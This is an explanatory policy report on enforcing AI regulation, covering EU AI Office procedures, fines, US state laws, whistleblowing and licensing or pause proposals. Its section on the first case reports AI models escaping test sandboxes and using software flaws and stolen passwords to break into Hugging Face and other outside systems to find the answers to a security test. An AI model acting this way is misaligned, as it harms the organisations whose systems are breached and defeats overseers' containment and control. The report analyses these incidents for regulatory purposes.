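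Testing is easier to arrange, because governments don't need a developer's permission to test published weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how Britain and the United States jointly assessed an open Chinese model in July.

*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry political and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is plausible, since the chairs say that no American open model offers the same mix of price and performance. The chairs criticize Chinese models but want more open weights from American developers, and they propose a national effort to build a competitive model.

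Supporters of openness have stronger arguments than price. Open weights let users keep private data in-house, and they let a small language community adapt a model that no large developer would adapt for it. Defenders can use the same hacking capabilities to find flaws in their own systems without depending on a few closed suppliers. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concludes that such benefits may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights. Tse and colleagues still want stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, and Z.AI, which published GLM-5.3, has now endorsed that position.

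## Enforcing the rules

If Larkmoor released its 400-billion-parameter model in Europe without running the hospital test and with half its technical documentation missing, nothing would happen until someone noticed and the AI Office decided how strongly to respond. The office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026 and has not yet used most of its powers.

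### The EU sequence

The first formal step is a request for information. Before sending it, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with Larkmoor, in effect a series of meetings. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Larkmoor's lawyers may reply, but Larkmoor stays responsible for what they write. If it doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

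If the answers don't settle the matter, the second step is an evaluation, and Larkmoor would have to give the AI Office or its experts access to the model.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measures the Commission can request next. It can ask Larkmoor to meet its basic duties, such as completing the documentation. It can ask for safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask Larkmoor to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but they are closer to orders because the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply.

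Larkmoor can avoid an order by offering commitments, such as running the hospital test within six weeks and taking no new customers until the model passes. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter, which is much faster than a contested case.

The Commission can fine Larkmoor only after formal proceedings, which follow the same implementing regulation as the Commission's access to models. The Commission first sends Larkmoor its preliminary findings. Larkmoor then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can ask for more time. It can see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Normally only named outside lawyers and experts may read the full file, and they may not share it with Larkmoor. After the decision, Larkmoor can go to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce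 or increase the fine.

Withdrawal from the market is one of the Article 93 measures, so the Commission can ask for it without fining anyone first, although people often describe it as the last step, after a fine.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures under Article 5(3) of the regulation before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement (one that looks sound on a first reading of the evidence) and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. If the AI Office learned that criminals were using Larkmoor's model against hospitals, it would not have to wait 21 days for Larkmoor's reply.

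A court may strike down the power to order interim measures the first time the Commission uses it. The European Commission based the regulation on two clauses of the Act that authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and neither clause mentions interim measures. A developer suddenly shut out of the European market would have good reason to argue that the legislature never gave the Commission this power. A legislature that wants a regulator to be able to order interim measures should say so in the statute.

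The regulation sets deadlines for developers but none for finishing a case. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step, even a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time when a court is reviewing the decision. Signatories of the Code of Practice must keep old documentation for ten years, so the evidence should normally still be available when the case ends.

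### What a violation costs

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The 3% limit is the higher of the two when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Revenue lost, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 11 |
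| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 11 |
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 110 |

The maximum fine is much harsher for a small company. A firm with a turnover of €50 million could lose 30% of its annual revenue. It would probably pay far less, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate and take account of commitments made under the Code, but Article 101 does not set a lower maximum for small firms.

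American penalties are far smaller. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers. A company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers earns $1 million in about 17 hours, and one with annual revenue of $20 billion earns it in 26 minutes. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature originally passed. Illinois adds the annual outside audit, which could give the state much of its evidence before anything has gone wrong.

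AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, contains no penalty of its own. It would most likely be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation and people who lost money can sue. The total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. If a developer with a million Californian users failed to publish one summary, a court could count one violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500, or one per user, with a maximum of $2.5 billion.

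A company that thought only about money would break a rule when

chance of a fine × size of the fine < cost of complying

Suppose testing would cost a firm with a turnover of €50 million about €2 million. With a fine at the €15 million maximum, the firm saves money on average by skipping the tests if the chance of being fined is below 13%. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a much higher maximum fine, so the same €2 million is worth spending even if the chance is only 0.4%.

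The calculation changes when compliance requires a delay. If a month's delay for testing cost the larger company €400 million in profit, it would gain by breaking the EU rule unless the chance of a maximum fine exceeded 67%. SB 53 doesn't directly require such a delay, but a company's own safety framework might, and the law penalises companies that don't follow their frameworks. Even a certain penalty of $1 million would not make the larger company wait.

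Real companies also care about lawsuits, customers and their staff's opinion of them. Still, a drafter shouldn't rely on fines alone to enforce a delay. Fines could rise with the profit from an early release, or the regulator could stop the release. The EU's strongest threat is therefore withdrawal from the market. If the company with €20 billion in annual sales made a fifth of them in Europe, it would lose €4 billion in revenue a year, more than six times the maximum fine.

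The EU should also settle how much it can charge a company for each day of delay. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", the usual way to make a company hand over documents, but sets no rate for them.

### The first case: OpenAI and Anthropic

On 16 July 2026, the model-hosting platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment. They found previously unknown software flaws and used them, along with stolen passwords, to enter Hugging Face's servers and look for the answers to a security test. The day before that acknowledgement, according to KQED, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model for escaping its test environment.

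Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. News reports describe both this case and OpenAI's as escapes, but the word fits OpenAI's better because Anthropic's models used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers three days after Anthropic's announcement. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the office wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor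 use after release.

She didn't name the recipients until October, when she confirmed in an interview that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (inside-it.ch, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the two American companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Among other things, it asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

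By late November the Commission had asked for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which places in the EU they had affected, and what each company had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Five months after the break-ins, the case was still at the first step of the sequence.

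### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence is the Act's exemption for research. Article 2(8), in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this settles the question. In remarks to Euronews quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he said that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests and that it was a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

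An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a stronger argument for Europe adopting such a rule than for thinking it already has one. The exemption depends on whether a model is on the market, and a model's escape doesn't place it on the market. Article 2(8) excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase suggests a planned trial, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test out of those conditions.

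The details of the OpenAI case strengthen the Commission's argument. Only one of the two models was unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe in July, OpenAI can't easily describe a test of it as research before release. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the breach under the AI Act. That makes it harder for OpenAI to deny outright that the Act applies, though it isn't an admission, because a cautious company reports when in doubt.

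Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues more broadly that the Act applies once a developer deploys a model internally, for instance by letting its staff use it for their work, or once people in the EU use the model's output. The exemption would then cover only testing before internal use. This reading would give the AI Office authority over much of what happens inside a developer, though it would help less with a model that had never left the test stage.

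People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would avoid the question of when a model reaches the market, but Scannell's objection would still apply if the duty to assess risk begins only at release.

A legislature can avoid this dispute with two sentences:

> A developer must keep a model under test inside its test environment, even if the exemption for research and testing applies. If the model reaches a computer system that the developer does not control, the developer must report this within 72 hours and cooperate with the regulator as it would for a released model.

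Without the first sentence, the law would begin to apply only after the damage.

California's SB 53 has a different gap. It covers a model from the start of training, but it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The Hugging Face incident would not qualify under that provision because nobody was hurt.

The companies may face action under other laws first. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent both companies formal demands for documents on 14 October, according to Axios's *Bot Mutiny*. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A company has the same duty to report a breach of its systems by an AI agent as any other breach, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). It is less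 clear who has committed an offence when the attacker is an agent.

### What the AI Office has done about training-data summaries

The AI Office is handling training data separately from the break-ins. In August it asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the companies had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. By early December the office had announced no fines for missing or inadequate summaries.

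Missing summaries are easier to deal with than vague ones, because it takes no interpretation to see that a summary doesn't exist. The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and a company that listed categories of website instead of domains could argue for years about whether that was detailed enough. The office could test the point with little effort by choosing one large provider and demanding the list of domains that the template requires.

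### How breaches come to light

Hugging Face discovered its own break-in, but outsiders would have known little about Anthropic's cases if Anthropic had not disclosed them. Members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

Besides advising, the panel of 60 independent experts can vote by simple majority to alert the AI Office to a model's systemic risk, which allows the office to request documents, evaluate the model or ask for measures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a third of the members (20 people) can also authorise a request for information, though the Commission decides whether to send it. The European Commission notes that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, becoming hard to monitor and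 improving themselves.

People with a stake in the matter can also report to the AI Office, which has opened three channels, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Through one, anyone can complain about providers of AI systems under the office's supervision. Through another, companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider. If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear them before it drops the case. The hospital with the triage tool could use this second channel to report that Larkmoor never sent the documentation it was owed.

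The third channel is for whistleblowers. For most of the violations in Larkmoor's story, an employee would be the best witness and perhaps the only one. An engineer would know that the team had stopped the hospital test after ten minutes, or that a deleted folder of pirated books had been used for training. The office promises to keep such reports confidential, but confidentiality helps less when only four people knew about the folder, so protection from dismissal matters more.

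SB 53 bars retaliation and makes large developers set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who saw the folder would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A drafter should extend protection to anyone who works for the developer, including contractors, since outside firms often build the tests and label the data.

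Outside trackers do some of the regulator's work for free. The AI Accountability Lab, which grades the EU summaries, publishes a list of models that seem to lack one, and an official could use it to start sending letters immediately. But trackers can check only what is public, so they can't identify developers whose confidential documentation is blank.

The regulator needs staff to read all these reports. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the AI Office had 145 staff in July, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is probably right for dangerous capabilities, but it would leave small developers like Larkmoor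 with almost no oversight.

### New York City's audit law

A law can be in force for years with hardly anyone obeying it. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that screen job applicants with automated tools must have an outside auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants that they use the tools. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

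*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 373 employers where they found no audit report did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply publishes nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish this from a violation.

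The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of the calls about these tools never reached the right department.

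Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. Patients whose conversations trained Larkmoor's model are in the same position. A regulator that waits for complaints will hear mostly from companies and publishers, who have lawyers and know what to look for.

The AI laws avoid some of these mistakes. Training compute is a clearer trigger than "substantially assist", and the AI Office can open a case without a complaint. But SB 53 still lets a developer decide whether it has "substantially modified" a model, and the EU's threshold also depends on the developer's own count of compute. The simplest correction is to require companies that think they are exempt to file a one-page statement of their reasons, so that a false statement would be a provable violation.

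### Developers abroad

A foreign developer that offers a model in the EU has the same duties as a European one, and it usually needs a representative there to answer requests.

The Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company that posts weights on a website but has no offices or bank accounts in Europe. It has five years to collect, but the extra time doesn't help if the company has no assets there. Withdrawing a model from the market works when a foreign company sells access from its own servers, but does little once people have downloaded an open model. In that case, the AI Office would have to turn to the websites that host the weights and the European companies that build on them.

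Political pressure also protects some foreign developers. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. A fine against OpenAI would quickly start a trade dispute. Before enforcement began, research and civil society groups wrote to the Commission asking it to use its powers anyway, because companies will judge from the first few months whether the rules matter.

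### Federal pre-emption in the United States

The federal government could stop American states from enforcing their AI laws. Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws by passing a federal one, but it has not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. That December President Trump directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

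The state laws therefore stand for now. The House proposal to override them is still a draft, and the Democratic majorities arriving in January make a bare override unlikely.

Developers have a fair case for one national standard, since fifty state definitions of a safety incident would help nobody. The danger is that Congress cancels the state duties before the federal regulator has finished writing its own, leaving a gap. A statute can prevent this by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

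### If enforcement fails

By 2028, large developers could be treating fines as a business expense and keeping models on the market while lawyers argue about exemptions. Some groups are already asking for stricter enforcement of the present rules. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell call for the full range of measures, up to removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. Their reason, according to Uuk, is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

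The next step up is licensing. Toh and Jain favour it for the most capable systems, and the MONITOR Act would introduce it in the United States. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, though two years later he told senators that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous". The main argument for licensing is that a model could not be sold until the regulator approved it, so any delay would hold back the developer. Without licensing, an understaffed AI Office can take five years to fine Larkmoor while the model stays on sale.

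Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues against licensing because it would concentrate power in the few organisations that get a licence and leave everyone else unable to defend against them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, doubt that licensing could work, because the cost of building a given model keeps falling and bad actors won't apply. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse.

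The case for licensing is strongest when enforcement fails because it is slow. If enforcement fails because nobody can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, licensing doesn't help much. The official who couldn't interpret Larkmoor's test results after release would be no better at interpreting them before release, and would face pressure to approve something.

A pause requires less judgment about individual models. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now sits on the EU's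 scientific panel, signed both. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calling for an international halt because they expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone.

Supporters of a pause point out that nobody knows how to control much stronger models and that some failures can't be corrected afterwards. The summer's break-ins strengthen the first point, since two leading developers could not keep models inside their own tests. Virkkunen made a more modest version of the argument in October, when she said a company shouldn't put a system it considers very dangerous on the market.

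Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two prominent AI researchers, opposed the pause proposed in 2023. They argued that governments should regulate products rather than research, and that a pause would delay benefits in medicine and education. Others object that a pause in one country would let its rivals take the lead. The quick arrival of GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, makes this a serious objection. A pause by treaty would answer it, but each country would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

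A regulator would need tests good enough to distinguish one model from another to run a licensing system, while to enforce a pause it would mainly need to know who is running large training runs. Those runs are hard to hide because they take thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The EU already makes developers report their largest runs, but it doesn't yet have a reliable way to find unreported ones.
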